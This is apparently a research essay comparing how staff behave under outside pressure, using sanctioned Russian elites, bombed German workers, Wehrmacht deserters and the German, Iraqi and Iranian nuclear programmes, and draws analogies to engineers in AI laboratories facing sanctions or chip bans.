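Telling people about the sanctions did not rally them behind the government. Some groups withdrew their support, and opinions of the country imposing the sanctions got worse. Support averaged 3.71 among people reminded of the annexation of Crimea and 3.59 among those reminded only of the sanctions, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, a small gap but one unlikely to be due to chance (p = .02). An apparent rally against sanctions may therefore be approval of whatever provoked them. The experiment probably understates the effect of sanctions, though, because they were more than two years old by then and the people who got no reminder already knew about them.

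Later polls suggest that hardship affected opinion among Russians who felt it, but that not many did. Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions* that Russians who felt economic strain were more likely to favour peace negotiations. This may be partly because people who already doubted the war were readier to notice, or to mention, higher prices. El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians* that respondents reported little impact and continued to support the war in Ukraine.

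### Russia's sanctioned business elite

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the assets of many of Russia's richest people. Hardly any of them turned against Vladimir Putin, although political scientists usually class his Russia as a personalist regime, which should have made its elite more likely than most to turn against him. According to Russia.Post, many of the oligarchs who got rich under Boris Yeltsin cautiously criticised the war but avoided saying who had started it. Only the banker Oleg Tinkov condemned it loudly, and he immediately had to sell his Russian business.

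Tinkov gained little in the West by condemning the war. He also renounced his Russian citizenship, but Coda Story noted in early 2023 that he was still on Britain's sanctions list. Britain removed him that July, more than a year after he first spoke out. Anyone in Moscow thinking of following him could see that he had lost his business at once and waited a long time for sanctions relief.

Putin, meanwhile, had property to hand out. According to an analysis of how the elite was adapting, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) and DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, a businessman close to the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov received a factory in occupied Mariupol and parts of the OBI and Starbucks chains, whose owners had left Russia. Officials and business people expected a wave of punishments for disloyalty. They also had no procedure for getting off the sanctions lists and no one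 to discuss it with, so they had little choice but to "hunker down in Russia".

Russia's billionaires lost money at first and then recovered. Ynet's *The carrot, stick and war* reports that Forbes counted 117 of them before the invasion and 83 a year later. Forbes's 2025 list had 140. Dobson (2026) argues in *How Putin Uses Western Sanctions to Control Russia's Billionaires* that sanctions, war profits and repression together made them dependent on the Kremlin.

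Reactions varied among the elite in ways that suggest having a way out mattered. Yeltsin-era oligarchs who lived abroad were among the most outspoken. Many in Putin's circle had been under sanctions since 2014 and, as the Kennan Institute points out, had long struggled to move their money into Western markets. By 2022 they had little left in the West to protect. They also owed their fortunes to Putin, so it is hard to tell how much of their loyalty came from the sanctions.

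Another commentary from the Kennan Institute argued that personal sanctions can work eventually. It cited the oligarch Mikhail Fridman's attempts to bargain for relief as a sign that the pressure was starting to work. Events have not yet supported this view, and Fridman was back in Moscow by October 2023.

Some members of the Russian elite turned fiercely anti-Western within three weeks and gave the sanctions as their reason, according to interviews used in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Russian Elites Are Standing By Putin* (2022). Most of the elite said nothing in public, but silence is weak evidence of loyalty in a country that punishes dissent. The article describes groups that professed loyalty to Putin while fighting each other for influence and resources, and suggests that such unity is unlikely to last. The most serious break came in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's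 Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Their quarrel was with the defence ministry, which wanted to bring them under its control.

### German workers under the bombs

The Allied bombing of Germany was a far harsher test of loyalty than sanctions. About 22 million civilians lived in places that were bombed, and roughly 305,000 died, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). The Survey's staff interviewed 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns and cities in June and July 1945, and compared places with different amounts of bombing. They also used official morale reports, factory records and interviews with managers.

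People in bombed German towns were more afraid, more defeatist and less trusting of their leaders than people elsewhere. They did not rally behind the Nazi government, and tended to direct their anger at it. But they were speaking to the victors just after the defeat, and had good reason to play down any loyalty they had felt.

The largest drop in morale was between towns with no bombing and towns with a little. In the most heavily bombed places, morale was no lower than in similar places that were bombed much less. The Survey gives two reasons. Heavy raids made people apathetic and easier to control, and people with poor morale tended to leave the worst-hit cities early. Those who remained therefore looked more loyal than the original population had been. The same could happen in an AI laboratory after its unhappiest people resign.

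Attendance at work is better evidence because it does not depend on how people later said they felt. Bombing hit Cologne very hard but only slightly damaged the city's Ford plant. The plant lost 17.6 percent of its planned hours in 1942 and 28 percent in 1944. Absences recorded as due to neither sickness nor air attacks were steady at 1.8 percent before the heavy raids, but rose to about seven times that rate by 1944. Across Germany, absence approached 20 percent of scheduled hours in the last months of the war, more than twice the wartime rate in Britain or the United States.

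Outright sabotage was rare. Four of 58 industrial informants in five heavily bombed cities knew of specific cases. Workers who opposed the regime mostly pretended to be ill, arrived late or worked slowly, and the raids gave them excuses. The Survey concluded that the bombing worsened hostility that already existed. Where there had been no such hostility, people were less likely to blame the Nazis for the raids. One informant said that workers in Hamburg became more hostile to the Nazis after raids, while the middle classes moved closer to them because only victory could restore what they had lost. This fits the previous section's argument that pressure amplifies existing divisions.

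Fear kept many people at work. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. But employers needed their workers, and reported absences fell in 1942 because plant managers had learned that reporting a worker could lead to jail and an even longer absence. A manager in an AI programme who depends on a few irreplaceable engineers has the same reason to overlook poor discipline, so the programme's records may make its staff look more committed than they are.

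A small case from Schweinfurt shows that being free to leave can affect whether people keep working under bombing. After the raids, prisoners of war who had signed labour contracts feared for their lives and refused to renew them, as the Geneva conventions allowed. German workers, who according to the Survey "must have loved their lives as much", could not quit.

The Survey estimated the loss from absence and slower work at 25 percent or more in the final six to eight months, and attributed a substantial part of it to low morale. But the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, writes in Outlook India's *Corporate Power* that attacks on cities had no appreciable effect on war production, and that fighter output rose in early 1944 after major raids on the industry. Both claims can be true, because a country can make up for lost hours with more workers and better management.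 That would be harder for an AI programme if the people who stopped trying were among the few who knew how to run a large training job.

### Why soldiers stay or desert

German soldiers kept fighting long after most civilians thought the war was lost. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948) gives the classic explanation. Shils and Janowitz, two American sociologists who had worked in Allied psychological warfare, drew largely on interrogations of prisoners. They argued that a soldier's behaviour depended mainly on his primary group, the few comrades he lived and fought with. He kept fighting as long as this group looked after him, respected him and had leaders he trusted. Political appeals from either side made little difference to most men, though a hard core of about 10 to 15 percent were committed Nazis who helped hold the others together.

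The German soldiers who deserted were often men who had never fitted in. Whole units gave way when casualties, retreat and lack of supplies broke up the small groups within them, or when the army put strangers together late in the war. Shils and Janowitz concluded from this that propagandists would do better to appeal to a soldier's worries about his survival and his comrades than to argue about Hitler.

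Later historians thought the small-group explanation left out too much. Omer Bartov noted that losses on the Eastern Front repeatedly destroyed these groups, but the army there kept fighting. Stephen Fritz puts more weight on ideology. Coercion also played a part, since the German military executed between 18,000 and 22,000 of its own people for desertion or undermining morale, according to Labyrinth Books' *Hitler's Deserters*. Small groups were probably one of several things that held the army together.

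The political scientist Jason Lyall argues in *Divided Armies* (2020) that armies perform badly when they send people to fight for a state that mistreats them. He and 134 research associates collected data on 229 states and other belligerents in 250 wars since 1800, as he explains in an interview with Mendez-Beck and Leaver, *Q&A with Members*. According to Strange Matters, the dataset has 825 observations, compared with 337 in the largest earlier one. It includes only conventional wars with direct battles and at least 500 battle deaths, as PRIO notes, so it excludes guerrilla wars.

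Lyall's main measure is the military inequality coefficient. Each ethnic group in an army gets a score of 0 if the state treated its members as full citizens before the war, 0.5 if it discriminated against them and 1 if it violently repressed them. The coefficient is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's share of the army:

coefficient = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ

Here p is a group's share of the army and t is its score. An army in which half the soldiers are full citizens, 30 percent face discrimination and 20 percent come from repressed groups has a coefficient of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. As the coefficient rises, Lyall finds more mass desertion and defection, more lopsided casualties and, at the extreme, armies that shoot their own soldiers to make them fight.

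He gives three reasons. Soldiers from mistreated groups doubt that the state will share the burdens fairly or reward their sacrifice. Soldiers from mistreated and favoured groups trust each other less and pass on less information. Mistreatment also strengthens ties within the targeted group, which helps its members plan an escape without the authorities finding out.

His favourite example is the Mahdist state in what is now Sudan. Its founder, the Mahdi, recruited many tribes and ethnic groups on equal terms and drove out Egyptian and British forces by 1885. His successor, the Khalifa, violently repressed many of the same groups but kept conscripting them. When Britain invaded in 1896, nearly two-thirds of the Khalifa's soldiers came from groups he had repressed, which alone puts the coefficient at about 0.65. Many deserted or defected, and he had some of his own men killed to keep the others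 fighting.

The British also had far better weapons by then, which could explain much of the defeat. Miller, reviewing *Divided Armies*, acknowledges such rival accounts but finds Lyall's careful matching of comparable cases convincing. The gap in weapons also explains losing more easily than it explains soldiers changing sides. Lyall measures how a state treated groups just before the war, so a high score cannot be the result of the state punishing groups that deserted during the fighting.

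### From oligarchs and soldiers to engineers

AI specialists differ from these groups mainly in that they can leave more easily. An oligarch cannot take a smelter abroad, and a German worker who quit in 1944 risked arrest, but an engineer can take her skills with her. The loyalty of Russia's billionaires is therefore weak evidence that engineers under sanctions would stay, and the departure of many Russian programmers after 2022 suggests they would leave. A researcher with a large block of unvested shares is more like the oligarch, because she would forfeit the shares by leaving.

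A foreign government could also offer an engineer more than it offered Tinkov. It can give her a visa and a job without deciding whether she shares responsibility for her government's actions. That question complicates any decision to release an oligarch's assets.

Control of rewards works less well in AI programmes. The Kremlin could hand an abandoned factory to a loyal businessman, and governments also pay most specialists in state projects. But to keep people with world-class skills, a government has to match foreign offers of pay, computing power and interesting work, and outside pressure takes some of these away. The government can reward managers more easily, and they may then stay loyal while their best engineers leave.

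Earlier grievances are probably the factor that applies best to AI programmes, because their effect does not depend on physical danger. Lyall's measure could serve as a rough check on a laboratory. If 70 of 100 researchers have full access, 20 are barred from sensitive projects because of their nationality and 10 are under investigation by the security service, scoring the groups 0, 0.5 and 1 as before gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. Being kept off a project is much milder than the violence Lyall was measuring, so the same score should mean less damage in a laboratory than in an army. But researchers can leave more easily than conscripts, so a smaller grievance may be enough to make them go.

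Small-group loyalty may work differently in a company than in an army. Loyalty to their squads kept German soldiers at the front partly because a squad had nowhere to go except into captivity. A research team, however, can move to a new employer together and keep its friendships and working habits. Close teams may therefore help a laboratory under pressure keep individual researchers, but make those who do leave more likely to go as a group.

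## What did scientists in nuclear programmes do under outside threat?

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for AI programmes under outside pressure. They depend on a few experts who are hard to replace, and governments keep much of the work secret. Foreign states have tried to stop several of these programmes with export controls, air raids, malicious software and murder. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can copy software but cannot take the large plants needed to enrich uranium.

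Few insiders in the German, Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes are known to have changed sides, and there is little good evidence that scientists sabotaged their own work. The governments themselves often did more harm to the programmes by driving out, jailing or bullying scientists.

### Did Heisenberg's group hold back?

Germany lost many of its best physicists before it had a nuclear programme. In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from state jobs, including university posts, and about a quarter of the country's academic physicists lost their positions. Two émigrés, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham in early 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their figure was too low, but it persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously.

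The German army started its uranium project in September 1939, and Werner Heisenberg became its leading theorist. The project probably never had more than about a hundred scientists, many of them part-time, while the American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In early 1942 the army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June, and the physicists surprised Speer by asking for so little money. They spent the rest of the war trying to build a reactor.

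The reactor needed heavy water, which came mainly from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. Norwegian resistance operatives attacked the plant with Allied support. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* counts this as one of only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure. American aircraft bombed the plant in November 1943, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. These attacks slowed the work, but no leading member of the project is known to have left or changed sides because of them.

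The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately steered officials away from a bomb. His best evidence is a wartime message. In early 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist doing nuclear research at a private laboratory in Berlin, gave it to a colleague who was emigrating to the United States. Houtermans warned that German physicists were working hard on a uranium bomb and that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, and he urged the Americans to hurry. A physicist at Princeton passed the message on to the US government in a letter that April.

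Houtermans's warning counts as a defection here because he sent secrets to a likely enemy of Germany. It is weaker evidence about Heisenberg, since it gives only someone else's account of his motives. Niels Bohr got the opposite impression when Heisenberg visited him in Copenhagen in September 1941. In letters he drafted after the war but never sent, Bohr recalled Heisenberg conveying that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

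In *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), the historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg was willing to serve the regime but got the physics wrong. Rose drew on transcripts from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence held ten German scientists in 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. On the night they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg explained to the chemist Otto Hahn how he would estimate the size of a bomb.

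He assumed that the explosion had to split about 10²⁴ atoms. If each split atom releases two neutrons that split two more, this takes about 80 steps, because 2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions in a random direction, so after 80 steps its typical distance from the start is

6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres

Heisenberg took this distance as the radius of the bomb and put the weight at about a ton, although a ball of uranium that size would weigh about 12 tonnes. He wrongly assumed that the whole chain of 80 steps had to fit inside the uranium. Many neutrons can escape as long as each step still produces more than it loses, so a bomb needs only tens of kilograms. About a week later he gave the other detainees a much better calculation.

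If Heisenberg had known the right answer for years and hidden it, he would have had little reason to give Hahn a wrong one in private, unless he suspected the microphones, and the recordings include him laughing off that idea. But the error can't explain why Germany had no bomb. Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he used to talk about 50 kilograms, and an army report of February 1942 had estimated between 10 and 100. Powers took Heisenberg's quick correction of the error as a sign that he had understood the problem all along.

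At Farm Hall that night, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, suggested that the physicists had failed because, on principle, they did not really want to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe it. Heisenberg gave a more ordinary reason. He said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have dared to advise the government to put 120,000 men to work on a bomb.

Heisenberg's remark fits the historian Mark Walker's account in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). The army asked whether a bomb could decide the war, the scientists gave a fairly honest picture, and the army chose not to fund an industrial effort. Walker sees neither resistance nor gross incompetence in the scientists' conduct. They had good reasons to be cautious, because the project kept young researchers away from the front and a promise they couldn't keep would have been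 dangerous. In early 1945, with Allied armies already in Germany, Heisenberg's team was still trying to get its last reactor to work in a cave in Haigerloch.

Walker's explanation seems the most convincing of the three because it depends on neither a secret plot nor a single disastrous error. It does not rule out private doubts. A scientist who was glad to hear that the bomb was impractical may not have looked very hard for a way to build one. That would be close to neglect in Hirschman's scheme, and it would leave almost no trace in records of the work.

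Even when a technical failure is obvious, the motive can be unclear. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. This left the German project dependent on Norwegian heavy water, while the Americans succeeded with purer graphite. Some writers later wondered if Bothe had got it wrong on purpose, but impurities in his sample explain the result well enough.

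### Iraq's programme grew after the raid

Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osiraq or Osirak, from France in 1975. Israel first tried to stop the project covertly. Its agents blew up reactor parts at a French plant in April 1979 and may also have murdered an Egyptian nuclear engineer and two Iraqi engineers, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. An online encyclopedia article, doc.surf's *operation opera*, reports that the killings caused panic among Iraqi scientists and that Saddam Hussein gave the senior ones cash and luxury cars to raise morale. The article is a weak source, but the gifts are plausible because employers often pay bonuses to keep staff who might leave.

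Saddam Hussein was frightening Iraq's nuclear scientists at the same time. In 1979 his security service arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a leading nuclear scientist who refused to work on weapons and spent more than a decade in prison. Hymans (2012) writes in *Botching the Bomb* that Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's top nuclear scientist, objected to the jailing of a colleague and was then detained himself. By spring 1981, dismissals and arrests had badly damaged the programme.

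On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's main reactor before it went into operation. Saddam released Jafar, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and put him to work on a secret bomb programme. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from several new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no such programme before the raid. She describes earlier efforts as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in CNAS 2012). The raid also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was technically harder than using the reactor to make plutonium.

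Everyone agrees that the programme grew, but estimates of its size vary greatly.

| Who gives the figure | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter, citing the Iraqi scientists Khidhir Hamza and Jafar | 400 scientists before the raid, 7,000 after it | $400 million before, $10 billion after |
| The journalist Bob Woodward, as quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* | 5,000 people | No figure in the quoted passage |
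| Hymans | No figure | $1 billion over ten years |

The two estimates of total spending differ by a factor of ten, perhaps because they cover different things, such as the weapons project alone or the whole nuclear establishment. Hamza is also a disputed witness. He left Iraq in the 1990s and became well known in the United States, but David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to believe that he exaggerated his experiences. Hamza had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because a defector is more useful to his hosts if the programme he left was large and dangerous.

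Even exact staff figures would be poor evidence of loyalty, because Saddam could order people to join and punish them for leaving. Hymans writes that the attack "awakened the nationalist pride of Iraq's nuclear scientists" and made them determined to succeed. Much of what is known about their mood comes from what they wrote or told interviewers long afterwards, when pride was a more comfortable explanation than fear. But early progress after the raid suggests that at least some of them really were determined.

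This enthusiasm didn't last. In May 1987, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Saddam's relative Hussein Kamel took over the project and abruptly replaced its main method of enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. Kamel set scientists against each other and made them repeat their colleagues' work. He asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi expected it to take two years but, afraid to say so, told him one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive rotor cracked on its first test.

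Obeidi's false estimate harmed the programme, though he was neither disloyal nor trying to sabotage it. He promised too much because he was afraid, and his boss then set a schedule that made the promise even harder to keep. An AI programme with frightened staff could have the same problem, especially if an anxious government wanted to hear that a chip ban had not slowed the work. Its leaders might keep all their engineers and still not know how the work was going.

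Iraq had no bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Braut-Hegghammer nonetheless thinks it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Hymans thinks it was much further away, because years of bullying had left the staff exhausted, cynical and divided. Reiter notes that in August 1990 Iraq had only one working centrifuge, with 1,000 planned, and had yet to solve several problems of bomb design. These details favour Hymans's view of how far away a bomb was, although Jafar expected the centrifuges by 1993 or 1994.

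### Hussein Kamel changes sides

Hussein Kamel, who had bullied the scientists, became Iraq's most important nuclear defector when he fled to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. He had been losing a struggle for money and power with Saddam's elder son, Uday, and seems to have feared for his life. UN sanctions had left the ruling family with less wealth to share, which may have worsened the feud, but nothing suggests that foreign pressure had turned him against the weapons programmes.

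UN inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August. He told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War, and he called Hamza a "professional liar". The inspectors may have learned more from Iraq's reaction to his defection than from the interview. The Iraqi government expected him to tell them everything, so it admitted to a larger biological weapons programme than it had declared and to a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. It then led inspectors to a huge collection of documents at his chicken farm and claimed that he had hidden them on his own initiative.

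Like Oleg Tinkov, Kamel lost his position at home before anyone abroad was ready to reward him. He hoped that foreign governments and Iraqi exiles would accept him as Saddam's successor, but neither wanted him. He went back to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

The scientists under Kamel had more reason to hate the regime, but hardly any of them defected while it could still punish them and their families. One exception was an engineer who told the Americans about Iraq's secret electromagnetic separators in 1991, after the war had weakened Saddam's control. Obeidi buried centrifuge plans and parts in his garden and gave them to the Americans only after the 2003 invasion. This suggests that opportunity mattered at least as much as loyalty.

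### Iran's faulty centrifuges

In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had reached the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran might have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

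Stuxnet also made Iran's managers suspect their own staff. The journalist David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind the attack, and that its planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves for the failures. According to his sources, managers shut down whole groups of 164 machines when a few failed, posted people in the plant to report what they saw, and dismissed some employees. These claims came from officials who were proud of the operation, but external sabotage could plausibly cause departures in this way. An AI laboratory whose training runs kept failing without explanation might also suspect innocent staff.

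Stuxnet did not stop Iran's nuclear programme for long. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges at its enrichment plants by late 2013, roughly twice as many as before the attack became public.

### The killing of Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, not all of whom had a clear connection to nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010, and within three months Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organisation. In November 2020, attackers shot Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Israel killed far more scientists, including Abbasi, during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. Israel's ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more.

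A campaign of this kind can weaken a programme by removing people it can't replace or by frightening others away. Israeli intelligence officials claimed the second effect, the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman reported in The New York Times Magazine in January 2012. They used the term "white defection" for scientists asking to move to civilian projects, though these scientists would be leaving the programme rather than defecting. Iranian media claimed the opposite, that hundreds of students had asked to switch to nuclear subjects after one of the killings. Both sides had an interest in promoting their accounts, and neither published figures that an outsider could check.

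Iran's uranium enrichment is easier to measure, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracked it. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in February 2010, a month after the first killing. In April 2021 it moved to 60 percent within days of an explosion at Natanz. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, based on the IAEA's figure of about 42 kilograms per bomb. The killings may have slowed the programme, but they clearly did not leave it without willing and capable staff.

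The programme employed thousands, so even after the four early deaths an ordinary engineer's risk was quite low. The risk was much higher for senior people whose names and addresses a foreign intelligence service might know. The 2025 killings hit a large part of that senior group at once. The ambassador argued that losing them together would set Iran back by years, while Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat who specialises in nuclear proliferation, expected younger scientists to work from the surviving blueprints. They disagree partly about how much tacit knowledge was lost with the dead men. American and Israeli bombs also wrecked the main enrichment plants, so the effect of losing the experts is difficult to separate from the effect of losing the machines.

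Hymans warned in 2012 that killing scientists was "a loser's bet", because it would unite the survivors behind leaders they otherwise had little reason to respect. Before 2025, the programme grew and Abbasi came back to lead it, which gives Hymans some support. But no one has published a reliable measure of what Iranian scientists thought before and after the attacks, so rallying behind their leaders is only one possible explanation. Higher pay, fear of punishment and a lack of jobs abroad could also have kept them at work.

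### Shahram Amiri and other alleged defectors

No alleged defection from Iran's nuclear programme is as well documented in public as Houtermans's message, which survives in a letter from 1941, or Kamel's statements to UN officials, who kept a record of them. The best-known Iranian case is Shahram Amiri, a researcher at a university with links to the Iranian military, who disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009. In one online video he later claimed that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said he was studying freely in the United States.

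In July 2010 he went to the Iranian interests section in Washington and asked to go home. American officials told reporters that he had come willingly, had given them useful information and had left behind about $5 million that he had access to. Iran welcomed him as a hero, then imprisoned him, and hanged him in 2016 for passing secrets to the enemy. Both governments eventually said he had given information to the United States, but they never agreed on how he got there. People who knew him suspected that he went back because he missed his young son and feared for his family.

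Amiri's case shows how much a coercer depends on what happens to defectors' families. The United States could offer him money and safety, but his wife and child were in Iran. In the earlier inequality, the penalty for leaving kept growing after he had left. In 2005 the CIA had started a programme known as the "Brain Drain" to attract Iranian defectors, and two years later the Los Angeles Times reported that it had brought out only a handful.

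Other alleged cases rest on still weaker evidence.

| Alleged insider | The claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The person who helped Stuxnet into Natanz | An Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence, or a Dutch engineer named Erik van Sabben | Press reports of 2019 and 2024 that relied on intelligence sources and disagree with each other |
| Reza Karimi | Caused the April 2021 explosion at Natanz and then left the country | Iranian state television |
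| Rouzbeh Vadi | Gave Israel information about a nuclear scientist killed in June 2025 | Iran's judiciary, which had him hanged that August |

Vadi had a doctorate in reactor engineering and worked at a nuclear research institute, so he could well have known something useful. But an Iranian conviction is poor evidence of spying. Maziar Ebrahimi, for example, confessed on Iranian television in 2012 to taking part in the murder of nuclear scientists. In 2019, after his release, he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he agreed to confess.

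After the 2025 war, an Iranian police spokesman said the public had helped identify suspects and officers had arrested as many as 21,000 people. Very few of them can have worked in the nuclear programme, so the figure is better evidence of the government's fear than of how many scientists had changed sides.

Israel found so many scientists at home, which suggests that it had good sources, but these need not have been nuclear insiders. It could have learned the addresses from phones, bodyguards, drivers or stolen documents. If the scientists' own security service still treats all of them as suspects, it gives loyal staff less reason to remain loyal, as Bischof and Fink's work on indiscriminate repression implies.

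### Do governments ruin their own programmes?

Iraq is a central case in Hymans's broader theory of why nuclear projects fail. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he counts seven dedicated projects that began before 1970, all of which produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote, in about 17 years on average, and Iran's result was still open. Nuclear technology had become easier to obtain, so he looks for the cause of the later failures and delays in how states manage their experts.

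Hymans argues that scientists work well when they have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal, most likely through national pride. States with strong professional institutions tend to give scientists this control. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power depends on personal ties to the ruler, leaders can interfere as they like, and they demoralise their scientists with threats and bribes. On this view, a foreign attack may temporarily help a badly run programme by giving its scientists the commitment that managers failed to create.

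Gaurav Kampani, a political scientist writing in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), raises a good objection to Hymans's explanation for the Iraqi failure. He points out that Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blames Jafar's own authoritarian management, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans replies that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks" and that Kamel made a bad situation much worse.

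Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that the Soviet Union built a bomb very quickly under Stalin. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders let physicists run their own work even within a police state. This answer is consistent with the point about how managers should treat scientists, but it weakens the claim that the type of state predicts this treatment. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismissed rival explanations too quickly, including how badly leaders wanted the bomb. The average of 17 years is based on only three countries, one of which, South Africa, was fast.

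Hymans leaves Germany out of his count, among the states that had merely "dipped their toes in the water", so it is not a direct test of his argument. The Nazi government drove away scientists it could have used, but during the war the physicists had a good deal of freedom. The army's decision not to build a bomb explains why Germany never had one better than government interference does.

Iran fits his theory less well than it seemed to in 2012, when the programme had taken 25 years to start accumulating 20 percent enriched uranium. Iran later built up a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, which shows that its programme could do difficult technical work under sanctions, sabotage and threats of murder. It did not build a bomb in those years, but American intelligence agencies assessed that its leaders had stopped the weapons effort in 2003 and not restarted it, so the lack of a bomb doesn't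 show that its scientists failed.

The closest parallel to a chip ban is the Soviet Union ending its help to China's bomb programme, which still succeeded. In 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give China a promised sample bomb, and the next year it withdrew its advisers. China named its first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested the device in October 1964. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general who protected the scientists from Mao Zedong's political campaigns. National resentment probably helped, but its effect depended on the experts still having someone who let them work.

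Many of Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists left without any foreign threat. Western programmes for peaceful nuclear cooperation gave them contacts and training abroad, and many emigrated. When President Tito ordered work on a bomb in 1974, he no longer had enough people to do it. Kampani notes that it is hard to tell whether they left for better pay or better science, and Fuhrmann doubts that the same thing happened in many other countries. But if Hymans is right about Yugoslavia, more scientists left its nuclear programme because of job offers and friendly contacts than are known to have left Iraq's or Iran's because of bombings and murders.

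## How often do insiders sabotage their own work, and what does it cost?

Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg held back the German bomb project. Quiet sabotage is just as hard to prove in other workplaces, but factories, government offices and software companies offer more cases to compare. In the best-recorded cases, the saboteur was usually an angry former employee who wasn't working with a foreign government. Most of these attacks cost the employer little, but a few cost millions of dollars.

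### Workers who could not leave

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, produced the secret *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) to encourage ordinary people in occupied Europe to waste the enemy's time and materials through small acts of damage, deliberate mistakes and lack of cooperation. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019) lists factory workers, train conductors and middle managers among the intended saboteurs.

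The OSS thought hatred of the occupier would not be enough to make ordinary citizens commit sabotage. It assumed that they very probably had no immediate personal motive, gained nothing from destruction and disliked ruining good tools, and that "purposeful stupidity" was contrary to human nature. It therefore planned to promise them specific benefits, such as the arrival of food or the removal of a hated official, because it expected abstract talk of liberty to convince few of them.

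A would-be saboteur also had to feel fairly safe and believe that many others were committing sabotage too. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, except that saboteurs can't see each other, so the OSS planned to tell them about other saboteurs by radio and leaflet. It even suggested publicising estimates of the share of the population involved. Wartime claims about how common sabotage was are poor evidence because they were meant to encourage more of it.

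Peugeot's factory at Sochaux in eastern France is a rare case in which outside pressure clearly led to insider sabotage. The factory worked for the German forces, and in July 1943 British bombers mostly missed it and killed more than a hundred civilians nearby. Harry Rée, a British agent, then offered to keep the bombers away if the Peugeot family helped saboteurs inside the factory. The family agreed, and from November 1943 saboteurs damaged important machinery there. Sabotage protected the workers' homes and most of the factory, a motive the OSS would have recognised.

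Claims that French workers and managers deliberately worked slowly are harder to check. Ford's French subsidiary supplied the German army from 1940 until the Liberation in 1944, and said after the war that it had built fewer vehicles than it could have. The historians Martin Horn and Talbot Imlay examined this claim in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II* (2014). Shortages of coal, steel and labour would have reduced output anyway, and once the new government began prosecuting collaborators, managers had good reason to claim they had worked slowly on purpose.

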